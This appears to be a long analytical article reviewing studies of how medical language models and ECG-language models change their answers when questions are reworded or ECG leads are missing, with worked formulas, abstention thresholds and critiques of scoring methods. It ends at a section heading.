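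Other tests add details about the patient. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a sentence giving the patient's race and sex in front of 150 MedQA questions. Across six models and six versions of the sentence, 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. MedGemma-27B had the lowest rate, 16.0%. But the sentence also gave an age, which defaulted to 45 if the question did not open with one, even when the patient was a newborn. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reasonable responses to a confusing case.

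*MedFuzz* (2024) is an early and often-cited example. In it, one language model repeatedly modifies an exam question to try to make another model answer wrongly. The stated aim was to violate the simplifying assumptions of exam questions and expose medical misconceptions and stereotypes. Alkaeed describes the modifications as minor rewording, but exposing a stereotype requires adding details about the patient, not just substituting synonyms. The results are also unsuitable as a flip rate, because the attacking model keeps trying until it finds the worst wording, which a doctor asking one question is unlikely to use.

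### How patients write

*The Medium is the Message* (2025) has the best control for chance among the studies of patient messages. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT started with 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit and 61 synthetic cancer cases, each a patient summary generated by GPT-4 with a patient's question attached. They altered these messages in nine ways. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, and the other seven changed only the style or the typing.

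GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or using a medical resource such as a laboratory test. To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate at which the advice changed when a model answered the unaltered message again. The table gives the remaining change in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

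| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Use a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The colourful and uncertain versions had the largest effects on home-management advice, but they are the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B rewrote those messages, and a clinician may infer something about how bad the pain is from a dramatic or hesitant tone. The white-space results are easier to interpret because extra spaces add no medical information. Adding them still changed the home-management advice 6.4 percentage points more often than chance.

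Many of the changes went in the more dangerous direction, from advice to seek care to advice to manage at home. Across all nine alterations, this change was about 4.6 percentage points more common than in the repeated answers. Where clinicians' own advice was available for comparison, Gourabathina and colleagues found that the share of patients wrongly told to manage at home rose by about four percentage points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates this result by reporting a 7–9% increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, that range refers to changed advice in either direction.

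The team also altered 1,333 case descriptions and asked the models for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the models received the whole written case and 7.6 points in the longer conversation with a simulated patient, although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation. On the written cases, extra white space lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and typing errors by 7.0, which is oddly similar for alterations that do quite different things to a text. A shared cause, perhaps in how the team prepared or scored the altered cases, may account for some of the fall.

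Whether clinicians are more consistent than models depends on how the question is changed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior researcher, told MIT News that follow-up work had found that models are fragile to changes that do not affect human clinicians. However, when MIT CSAIL replaced case descriptions with summaries or conversations in its MedPerturb dataset, clinicians changed their recommendations more than the models did, by about 20%. The clinicians were not necessarily wrong to do so, because a summary can leave out something a doctor would have used.

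*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on similar messages. Rewriting messages in an uncertain tone led models to recommend too little care for a patient with a week of painful swallowing and too many resources for one with stomach pain. Most physicians gave the same advice for both versions of each message. These examples show that the same change of tone can lead models to recommend either more or less care, depending on the patient.

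Formal language can also make models more likely to accept a false claim. According to Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when they were written in the style of a Reddit post and 46% of the time when they were in formal clinical language. The apparent source changes along with the wording. A claim in a hospital discharge note appears to come from a doctor, which is some reason to give it more weight than a stranger's post online. But a 46% failure rate suggests that models give the format far too much weight.

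### Diagnosis against management

In the MIT results, advice on managing at home changed more than advice on visiting a clinician. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) found a related difference between diagnosis and treatment. The study used six invented emergency cases, such as pneumonia progressing to sepsis, each told in three stages. Three locally run models divided probability among ten diagnoses and, separately, among eight actions. Harada wrote 21 versions of the prompt and compared each with the neutral one.

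The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)). The distance is 0 if the sets are identical, and its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms. On that scale, a shift from 70/30 to 50/50 between two options gives about 0.17, and a shift from 90/10 to 50/50 gives about 0.38.

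| Model, with the ordinary prompt | Diagnosis distance | Action distance | Top action changed at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.151 | 0.196 | 39% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.157 | 0.328 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.253 | 0.359 | 47% |

Rewording changed every model's choice of action more than its diagnosis, and the same was true under two other sets of instructions. This is plausible, because two doctors can agree that a patient has pneumonia and still disagree about when to move the patient to intensive care. A small shift in caution may change the decision without changing the diagnosis.

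The design exaggerates the effect, though, because the models had to divide 100% of their probability between the actions, while a patient with sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and oxygen together. A change in the top action may only mean that antibiotics and oxygen have swapped ranks in a plan that contains both. Gemma 3 12B was inconsistent even within a single answer. At the last stage, it gave the highest probability to its stated first choice only 39% of the time.

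Several of the 21 versions did more than reword the case. Some made it sound urgent or told the model how much risk to accept, and either change might lead a good doctor to act differently. Harada also did not subtract the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The study makes a reasonable case for testing treatment advice separately from diagnosis, but its percentages don't measure how often rewording alone changes an answer.

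### Why the figures differ, and how old the models are

Using everyday words caused a net accuracy loss of 1.4 points, while shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of answers. These figures differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the kinds of change differ. PSF-Med's per-question rates also cover several paraphrases of each question, while Zhao and Yang tested only one everyday version.

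The share of questions with at least one flip can also vary with the type of question and the source of the data. On the Boston X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that this share was 15.6% for MedGemma-4B across all questions and 18.2% for questions that asked whether a finding was present. CheXagent's rate was instead lower on those questions, at 28.1% compared with 32.6% overall. MedGemma-4B's rate differed more between datasets, reaching 42.4% on the Valencia X-rays with almost the same number of paraphrases per question. The Valencia images came from another hospital, and the questions came from disease labels instead of an existing set of clinical questions, so it is unclear which difference caused the higher rate.

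Model size is a poor predictor of how often rewording changes an answer. Leaving aside the conflicting MedGemma results, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the original MedGemma-4B have the same number of parameters, but the newer model changed its answer on 9.3% of the Boston questions and the original on 15.6%. The newer model's training seems to have helped. A model can also rarely change its answer because it makes little use of the image.

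Most of the tested models are small, old or both. *Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026, but its best-known model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. In *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model* (2026), one of the few studies with a newer model, Wang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for dietary advice for 30 invented patients with kidney stones. With an ordinary prompt, its advice passed a safety check in 25 cases when the facts were in a structured summary and in 27 when they were in a patient's words. With a detailed prompt based on clinical guidelines, it passed in all 30 cases with either format. The study did not count how often the answer changed between formats, and 30 cases are too few to detect a modest effect of wording.

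As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how rewording medical questions affects the answers of any model released in the second half of the year. Newer models may well be more stable, but studies of earlier models cannot show whether they are.

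## What a missing lead takes away, and what a model should then do

A correct answer should stay the same when a question is reworded, because the evidence hasn't changed. Removing a lead does change the evidence, and whether the answer should also change depends on which lead is missing and what the doctor asked. Removing lead III from an otherwise complete recording loses no information, but removing lead V4 can make a question unanswerable.

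### Twelve traces, eight measurements

The six limb leads come from only three electrodes. If R, L and F are the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg, lead I is L − R, lead II is F − R and lead III is F − L. The other three limb leads each compare one electrode with the average of the other two, so aVR, for example, is R − (L + F)/2. With a little algebra, leads I and II give the other four:

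- III = II − I
- aVR = −(I + II)/2
- aVL = I − II/2
- aVF = II − I/2

Any two of the six limb leads determine the other four. If lead I reads 0.8 millivolts at some instant and lead II reads 1.0, then lead III must read 0.2, aVR −0.9, aVL 0.3 and aVF 0.6. The chest leads can't be calculated this way because each has its own electrode, so a standard ECG contains eight independent leads, two from the limbs and six from the chest. ECG-JEPA, one of seven published ECG models that Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, takes advantage of this by using only leads I, II and V1 to V6.

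This redundancy protects against lost traces but not lost electrodes. A file that lacks lead II but contains leads I and III has lost no information, because II = I + III. If the right-arm electrode comes off, leads I and II are both lost, and lead III alone cannot restore them.

A tester who overlooks the formulas can also make mistakes. Suppose the tester blanks lead II and asks whether its T waves are inverted. A capable reader could rebuild the trace exactly from leads I and III and answer. A benchmark that accepted only abstention would penalise the more capable reader.

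Chest leads resemble their neighbours, so a computer can estimate a missing one but not calculate it exactly. *BiMa-ECGSR* (2026), a study of lead reconstruction, describes systems that record the limb leads and two chest leads and estimate the others by regression. Formulas fitted to the general population become less accurate as the number of recorded chest leads falls. Formulas fitted to one patient need an earlier twelve-lead recording of that patient, which a new emergency patient may not have.

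### The heart's axis and the anterior infarction

A single ECG lead may only partly determine the heart's axis. Doctors measure the axis as an angle, with 0° pointing to the patient's left and positive angles pointing downwards. An axis from −30° to +90° is normal, and one from −30° to −90° is left deviation. Lead I measures along 0°, so its QRS complex is positive on balance for any axis between −90° and +90°. A positive lead I therefore fits both a normal axis and left deviation. Lead II measures along +60° and is positive between −30° and +150°. When lead I is positive, a positive lead II therefore means the axis is normal, and a negative lead II means left deviation.

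Two patients can have the same net QRS amplitude in lead I, +0.5 millivolts, but different axes. If lead II is +0.7 millivolts in one patient and −0.4 in the other, their axes are about +46°, which is normal, and −56°, which is left deviation. A model that receives only lead I can rule out right deviation, which would make lead I negative, but it cannot distinguish a normal axis from left deviation. A negative lead I would have ruled out both of those, so how much a missing lead matters depends on the patient as well as the question.

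An anterior infarction damages the front wall of the heart, whose activity the chest leads record directly and the limb leads hardly record at all. *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with an ECG encoder adapted to several sets of leads. The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged ECGs that have the condition, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score the condition's prevalence, about 14% for anterior infarction, and a perfect classifier would score 100%.

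| Finding | Six limb leads | I, II and V2 | Twelve leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) | 94.5% | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| Inferior infarction (lower wall) | 78.7% | 76.4% | 79.1% |
| Anterior infarction (front wall) | 54.4% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Incomplete right bundle branch block | 25.4% | 63.3% | 74.1% |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened muscle) | 59.9% | 60.2% | 76.7% |

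For anterior infarction, the score was 54.2% with only leads I and II. Adding the other four limb leads raised it by 0.2 points, as expected from the formulas, while adding V2 instead raised it by 31.3 points. For hypertrophy, adding V2 hardly helped, probably because doctors diagnose it partly by adding up voltages from several chest leads.

For inferior infarction, the score rose from 75.8% with leads I and II to 78.7% with all six limb leads, although the other four can be calculated from those two and so contain no new information. The difference may be chance, or the encoder may not have derived the extra leads itself, in which case supplying them could still help.

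### Absent, flat, noisy and swapped leads

When an ECG is missing a lead, some software gives the model only the remaining leads. More often, the software fills the gap with zeros, which appear as a flat line. Coppola and colleagues point out that a detached electrode produces the same flat line. The model then cannot tell an unrecorded lead from a badly recorded one.

A noisy lead still contains some evidence, so the right response depends on how bad the noise is. Han and colleagues added light noise and slow drift to ECGs from a set of ECG conversations and gave them to eleven versions of an ECG-language model. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.13 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the language model makes little use of the signal. That may be true, but the noise was only 5% of the signal's own variation, and a cardiologist would probably have given the same answers. Stronger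 noise, or noise confined to the lead in question, would test this better.

Swapped leads are more dangerous than missing ones because every trace still shows a signal. If a nurse reverses the two arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down, leads II and III change places, and so do aVR and aVL. The patient with an axis of +46° now appears to have one of +134°, which is right axis deviation. No information is lost, and a careful reader might notice that the P wave in lead I points the wrong way, but a model that relies on the labels will give a wrong answer with high confidence.

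The closest evidence on mislabelled leads comes from a chest patch whose single trace matches none of the standard twelve. Coppola and colleagues put the trace into each of the twelve input positions in turn and left the other eleven flat. With the same heartbeats, one published model, HuBERT-ECG, correctly ruled out atrial fibrillation in 94.9% of recordings without it when the trace was in one position, but only 7.0% when it was in another. This shows how much a model can rely on a lead's label, although it isn't quite a test of swapped leads because no position was correct.

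It also matters whether anyone tells the model that a lead is missing. Given a note that V4 was not recorded, the model can go straight to working out what the other leads can settle, but without the note it must first detect the gap. A study that always includes such a note therefore tests only part of what a hospital needs, because an electrode may come loose without anyone noticing.

### The best answer from the remaining leads

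Suppose the leads that remain are *r*, the missing ones are *m* and the question is *q*. The model should aim for P(y | r, q), the probability of each answer *y* given the remaining leads and the question. In principle, this is the answer from the complete ECG, averaged over every form the missing traces could have taken and weighted by how likely each form is:

P(y | r, q) = ∫ P(y | r, m, q) p(m | r) dm

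The result can differ from what the complete ECG would have shown for this patient, and that does not make it a mistake.

Suppose 100 patients have identical lead I traces, and ten of them have an infarct that shows only in the chest leads. Given lead I alone, the best answer for each patient is a 10% chance of an infarct. A model that answers "no" every time is 90% accurate but misses all ten infarcts.

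Another common measure, the AUROC, would reveal the problem. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50%. A model must give identical traces identical scores, so its AUROC among these 100 patients is 50%, however high its accuracy is.

Reduced-lead tests usually remove leads from complete ECGs and keep the original labels, as Coppola and colleagues acknowledge. This is a reasonable way to measure how much diagnostic information is lost, but a poor way to mark a single answer, because a model gets full credit for guessing "no" correctly and none for saying that lead I is not enough to answer the question.

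Depending on the question, a model should keep its answer, give it with less confidence, or abstain and perhaps ask for the missing data:

| Question | Missing | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| What is the heart rate? | V4 | Keep the answer, since the other leads show it |
| Which way does the axis deviate? | II only | Keep the answer, since II = I + III |
| Is there an anterior infarction? | V4 | Answer from the other chest leads, usually with less confidence |
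| Which way does the axis deviate? | All but a positive lead I | Rule out right deviation and ask for another limb lead |
| Are the T waves in V4 inverted? | V4 | Abstain and ask for V4 |

In the infarction example, clear signs of damage in V2 and V3 are enough to answer "yes" even when V4 is missing. If V2 and V3 look normal, a "no" is unsupported because the damage might still have been visible in V4.

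### When a model should abstain

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c* and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when:

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%, and at 99 times as much, it rises to 99%.

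For each of the 100 patients with identical traces, "no" has a 90% chance of being right. The model should answer "no" only if a missed infarct is less than nine times as bad as a right answer is good, and most doctors would consider it far worse than that. Answering "yes" for everyone would be wrong 90 times out of 100, so the model should abstain unless false alarms do very little harm.

Abstaining also does harm if it delays treatment. If that harm is *a*, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and a = 4, the model should answer once it is more than 50% sure.

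Asking for the missing lead changes the calculation again. If a complete ECG would settle the question, asking is worth 1 − *k*, where *k* is the burden of obtaining it. That burden is a minute of a nurse's time for a hospital patient with a loose electrode, but a trip to a clinic for someone at home with a smartwatch. The right response can therefore differ between the two settings, even when the trace and the model's confidence are the same.

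The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and missing leads can make them inaccurate. Coppola and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold for atrial fibrillation on hospital ECGs, aiming to clear 90% of patients without the condition. They used the same thresholds on single-lead recordings from a handheld device. Four of the seven published models flagged almost every recording, clearing at most 6.2% of the people without atrial fibrillation. The other three caught at most 11.0% of the people who had it. An abstention threshold that a hospital set on complete ECGs could fail in the same way when leads are missing.

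### From twelve leads to two

The best-known test of reduced leads is the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2021, an open competition subtitled "Will Two Do?" Teams built classifiers for twelve, six, four, three and two leads. These five sets contain only three different amounts of information. The six-lead set adds nothing to the two-lead set, because all six limb leads can be calculated from leads I and II with the formulas above. The four-lead set adds only lead III to the three-lead set of I, II and V2, and lead III is II − I.

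Coppola and colleagues report that scores in the Challenge changed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two. This does not establish that two leads are sufficient, because the teams knew the lead sets in advance and trained for them. The Challenge also scored only 30 conditions, all of which doctors diagnose from the ECG itself, and its reduced-lead recordings were hospital ECGs with leads deleted.

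A small change in an average can also hide a large change in one diagnosis. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, the average AUROC over 98 labels fell from 93.6% with twelve leads to 90.8% with leads I and II, while the precision-recall score for anterior infarction fell from 88.4% to 54.2%. So two leads are adequate for many findings but a poor choice for some of the most urgent ones.

The losses are much larger when a model has not been trained to handle fewer leads. Coppola and colleagues trained the seven published models on twelve-lead ECGs and tested them on one or two leads without retraining. For six of the seven, they replaced the missing leads with zeros. The table shows the average loss of AUROC across 24 sets of diagnostic and prognostic tasks. It also includes RELAY, the team's own model, which processes only the available leads.

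| Input | Loss for the seven published models | Loss for RELAY |
|---|---|---|
| Lead I | 14.5 to 34.9 points | 12.1 points |
| Lead II | 13.6 to 32.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Two random leads | 11.9 to 26.5 points | 7.7 points |
| One random lead | 19.9 to 32.4 points | 13.0 points |

Much of this loss seems to come from how the models handle missing leads, and less from the lost evidence. Rhythm shows in every lead, and Lewis and colleagues' adapted encoder scored an AUROC of 93.6% for rhythm disorders from lead I alone, against 96.9% from all twelve. Yet with one random lead, the unprepared models lost about as much on rhythm (27.6 points) as on everything else (27.1 points). They should have lost less on rhythm if missing evidence were the main problem.

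Some of the loss occurs because ECG-JEPA ignores leads III, aVR, aVL and aVF. When the one remaining lead is among those four, the model receives only flat lines. That should happen in a third of random draws, and it may explain why ECG-JEPA lost 24.2 points with a random lead but only 14.5 with lead I.

The comparison with RELAY needs some caution because its developers ran the test and RELAY also differs from the other models in size and training data. Their experiments on RELAY alone are better evidence. A version that filled missing leads with zeros, in training and in use, scored 5.6 to 6.4 points lower than one that left them out. Filling with zeros only in training lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so most of the drop came from the flat lines the model received in use. These experiments covered six diagnoses and one kind of network, and results may differ for other models.

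Real devices are harder still, because their electrodes sit in different places and nobody supervises the recording. Some of the published models did no better than guessing on them. On handheld recordings, the seven published models had AUROCs from 41.3% to 80.8%, and RELAY had 87.6%. On the chest patch, the published models averaged 48.1% to 70.4% over the possible input positions, and RELAY scored 81.5%.

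Other recent work is consistent with the anatomy. *Tracing the Heart's Pathways* (2025) found that performance fell when V1 to V6 were missing and held up better when the remaining leads included both limb and chest leads. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on noisy and incomplete recordings so that it could work with any subset of the twelve leads. The classifier ranked first or second across the signal conditions they tested on PTB-XL.

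Another approach is to reconstruct the missing leads and pass all twelve traces to an ordinary model. *BiMa-ECGSR* has two versions, one that predicts a single best trace and one that uses a diffusion model, which can generate varied samples. Reconstruction gives the ordinary model the input format it was designed for, which should reduce the losses that flat lines cause, but it cannot supply evidence that the recorded leads never contained. For the 100 patients with identical lead I traces, a single best guess at the chest leads would be the same for everyone and would look mostly like the healthy majority. The next model would receive twelve plausible traces, with no indication that eleven were generated unless the software labelled them. A diffusion model could show the uncertainty by generating many versions, some with an infarct and some without.

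There is much less evidence on ECG-language models than on classifiers, although one few-shot study has both removed leads and reworded questions. Selivanov and colleagues found that, with complete ECGs, ECG-LLM correctly answered 93% to 100% of yes/no questions about complete bundle branch block, but generally only 58% to 86% of questions that place an infarction or poor blood supply in a particular wall of the heart. The questions about location depend most on particular leads, which suggests that a missing lead would do the most harm where the model is already least accurate.

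### Models with only part of the case

Text cases offer more evidence on whether models abstain at all. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave small language models medical questions with an extra option to abstain. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 2.7% of questions and got 68.7% right. On altered versions of the questions, its accuracy fell to 53.1%, but it abstained on only 3.6%. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B got 35.6% right and abstained on 1.4%. By the rule above, answering that often at that accuracy is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.55 times as much harm as a right answer does good, an assumption that is hard to defend in medicine. However, these models are old and very small, and larger ones abstain more.

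*ClinTraceBench* (2026) used 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record never mentions, so the right response was always to say that the information was insufficient. The table shows how often four models gave an answer anyway.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64.5% | 11.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 10.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
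| Claude Sonnet | 79.6% | 7.4% | 25.3% |

All four models gave more unsupported answers with the full record than with the last visit alone, even though neither contained the fact in question, possibly because a long record has more material that looks relevant. Similarly, eleven healthy-looking leads might lead a model to answer a question about the missing twelfth, though nobody has shown that here. The high rates of unsupported answers with no record at all resemble the behaviour of models that describe images they never received. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on this test, so it needs matching questions that the record does answer.

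Abstaining also covers two actions, asking for more information and handing the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, separated them. They presented each of 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its facts revealed, which made 200 situations, and did not tell the models how much was hidden. In each situation, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra chose whether to diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations.

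Qwen responded with a request for more information in 80% of cases when given a quarter of the facts, and in 50% when given all of them. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, both with three-quarters of the facts and with all of them. Qwen's requests when it had all the facts were reasonable if those facts fitted several diseases, because the model had no way to detect that no more were available, and a real patient can always answer another question.

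Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time when it received the fact it had asked for, compared with 57.1% when it received a random fact. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the rate of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. Qwen may have become more likely to give a diagnosis without having better evidence for it. An ECG-language model that asks for lead V4 would also need to be tested for whether its answers improve once it receives the lead.

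The amount of missing information is a poor guide to whether a model should ask. An example from *When to Stop Asking* (2026) uses the CHADS2 score, which estimates stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. Doctors commonly treat a total of two or more as high risk. One patient is 80 and has heart failure but not diabetes, and the description omits blood pressure and stroke history. The other has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the description omits age and stroke history. Both descriptions lack two of the five factors, so a model that counted gaps would treat the patients alike. But the first patient already has two points, so the missing facts cannot change the decision, while the second has only one, so either missing fact could change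 it.

Free-text answers also raise the problem of who decides whether a response was cautious enough. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reply. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express suitable doubt or ask a question. In a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges each rated between 66% and 84% as appropriate, while the stricter of two independent clinicians rated 52% as appropriate.

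The deletions were uneven. Of the 33 different prompts behind that sample, 24 broke off mid-word, which strongly suggests that something is missing, and 14 were still answerable. Among replies to clinical questions that had become unanswerable, the gap between the AI judges and a panel of three physicians widened from 21 to 29 percentage points. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, and the more lenient of the two independent clinicians accepted 70% of the full sample.

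## An ECG study that tested both rewording and missing leads

In *Electrocardiogram—Language Model for Few-Shot Question Answering with Meta Learning*, presented at the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in June 2025, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested an ECG-language model on reworded questions and, separately, on ECGs with most of the leads removed. They concluded that the model copes well with both, and its scores do hold up. But its scores on yes/no questions hold up so well with eleven leads missing that the model may be making little use of the ECG.

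### Episodes, classes and a frozen language model

Few-shot learning means adapting a model to a new task from a handful of labelled examples. For this, Tang and colleagues sorted the single-ECG questions in ECG-QA into classes, each pairing an attribute with an answer. In the class "atrial fibrillation, yes", every question asks about atrial fibrillation, though the wording varies, and every answer is yes. The team kept about a fifth of each kind of class for testing: 32 of 156 yes/no classes, 50 of 250 choice classes and 52 of 260 open classes. No class is in both the training and the test data.

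Training and testing proceed in episodes. In an N-way K-shot episode, the model gets K labelled examples from each of N classes (the support set), then answers further questions from the same classes (the query set). The tests of wording, leads and prompts all used two-way five-shot episodes, so the model had ten labelled examples each time.

The language model in these tests was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Its weights stay frozen, and so do those of the ECG encoder. Only the fusion module between them, which does the job of a projector, learns. If θ stands for the module's weights and L for its error on the support set, each update within an episode is:

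θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here α sets the step size. The module makes five updates per episode during training and, by default, fifteen when it adapts to a test episode. Training also adjusts the starting weights so that the module can do well on the query set after only a few updates.

According to an earlier version of the team's dataset card, *FSL_ECG_QA_Dataset* by jialucode, the team merged ECG-QA's training, validation and test data, which Oh and colleagues had split by patient, before forming the classes. The same recording could then appear in training with one question and in testing with another, which might raise all the scores.

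### What the accuracy figures count

Tang and colleagues compare each answer with the correct one token by token and report the share of tokens that match, rather than scoring the whole answer as right or wrong. If each word is one token, a model that answers "left axis deviation" when the correct answer is "right axis deviation" scores 67%, even though it gave the opposite finding.

This should matter less for yes/no questions, since their answers are one word, but the yes/no figures are odd too. The study also reports BLEU-1 and ROUGE, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference. For one-word answers, both should equal the accuracy. The two scores match each other to the decimal in all eight few-shot runs, but they are 10 to 22 points below the reported accuracy.

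One explanation is that the accuracy score includes a second token, such as an end-of-answer marker, that the model almost always gets right. If that token counts for half of each answer and is always right, a model that gets a share *p* of the questions right will have an accuracy of (1 + p)/2. The last column of the table applies that formula.

| Yes/no run, five examples per class | Reported accuracy | BLEU-1 and ROUGE | Accuracy with one free token |
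|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, two-way | 89.0% | 75.8% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, five-way | 82.4% | 60.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-way | 90.3% | 79.9% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five-way | 84.6% | 66.2% | 83.1% |

The formula comes within about two points of the reported accuracy in these runs and in the four with ten examples per class. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and Tang and colleagues do not describe such a token. If it is right, Gemma answered about 76% of the yes/no questions correctly in the main run, not 89%. Differences in whole-answer accuracy between any two yes/no runs would also be about twice as large as those in the tables.

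On open questions, going from two-way to five-way episodes raised Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 69.6% but lowered its ROUGE score from 43.7% to 34.2%. More classes should make the task harder, so the ROUGE result is more believable.

### Same wording, different wording

| Wording | Yes/no | Choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 89.0% | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| Different | 86.5% | 84.7% | 42.5% |

Tang and colleagues call this a modest decrease and take it as evidence that the model is resilient to natural variation in language. That is fair for the choice questions and perhaps for the yes/no questions, but the model lost 6.1 points on open questions, an eighth of its score.

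It isn't clear what the two rows compare. Presumably the query questions share the wording of the support examples in the "same" row but not in the "different" row. But the "same" scores are identical to those of the main run, whose classes already mix several wordings. One of the team's example pairs also matches "Is [SCP code] present in this ECG?" with a question about "any signs" of it, and the two don't mean the same thing for every diagnosis.

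The larger problem is that a change in accuracy does not show how many answers flipped. If both rows covered the same questions and the scores were true shares of right answers, anywhere from 2.5% to 24.5% of the yes/no answers could have flipped. On choice questions, where accuracy barely moved, the range would be 0.2% to 30.8%. Tang and colleagues do not report how often the answer about a given ECG changed, so the table cannot be used to narrow these ranges.

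Changing the prompt format, by contrast, lowered accuracy. On choice questions, the standard prompt puts the label "question:" before the question and "answer:" after it. With the question alone, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.4%. It was 80.1% with a third version, which dropped the labels but added a note that the answer could be both, neither or one of the options in the question. Tang and colleagues conclude that explicit cues help the model and that prompt format is critical.

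That conclusion seems right, but it fits poorly with the claim of resilience. Removing the labels, which contain no medical information, did more damage than either rewording the question or removing eleven of the twelve leads.

### Lead I alone

| Leads | Yes/no | Choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 89.6% | 79.6% | 47.5% |
| I and II | 89.0% | 84.2% | 45.7% |
| I, II and V3 | 88.9% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
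| All twelve | 89.0% | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Tang and colleagues call the yes/no score from lead I surprisingly high. They take it to mean that the model has learned to extract the relevant features from whatever data it receives, which would make it useful where a full ECG is hard to obtain. They also think adding leads helps overall, especially lead II on choice questions.

The benefit of extra leads is hard to see in the yes/no column, where the score with lead I alone is 0.6 points higher than with all twelve. The other columns do not rise steadily either: adding lead II lowered the open score by 1.8 points, and adding V3 lowered the choice score by the same amount. More evidence should not make a competent reader worse, so swings of about two points are probably noise. The tables have no error bars to check this against, whereas Oh and colleagues trained each of their models with three random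 seeds and gave confidence intervals. If noise is roughly two points, the 4.9-point loss on choice questions and the 6.1-point loss from rewording open questions may be real, while the 2.5-point loss from rewording yes/no questions is borderline.

The yes/no score did not drop, which is surprising because lead I cannot separate a normal axis from left deviation and records little of the front wall of the heart. Even RELAY, which its developers built to work with missing leads, lost 12.1 points of AUROC with lead I alone, although that is a different measure on different tasks.

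The score is also surprisingly high. Oh and colleagues trained three ordinary ECG classifiers on ECG-QA to estimate the best yes/no score that a model could reach. With complete ECGs, the best classifier averaged 83.1% across attributes, and taking the best classifier for each attribute gave 85.4%. Tang and colleagues' model scored 89.6% with only one lead. Tang and colleagues compare their results with an "upper bound" of 74.6%, 57.1% and 41.0% for the three question types, but those figures are the scores of Oh and colleagues' best question-answering model. Part of the gap between the two groups' scores comes from the scoring method, since Oh and colleagues required exact matches. The rest suggests that the few-shot task is easier than it looks.

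How the team removed the leads also affects what the result means. The encoder was pretrained on ECGs with each lead hidden at random half the time, so it had already processed incomplete recordings. Tang and colleagues do not state whether the support examples in the lead test were also incomplete. If they were, the test resembles a clinic that always uses a one-lead device and adapts its model to it. If only the query ECGs lacked leads, the test is harder and resembles electrodes coming loose without warning.

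### How the question could give away the answer

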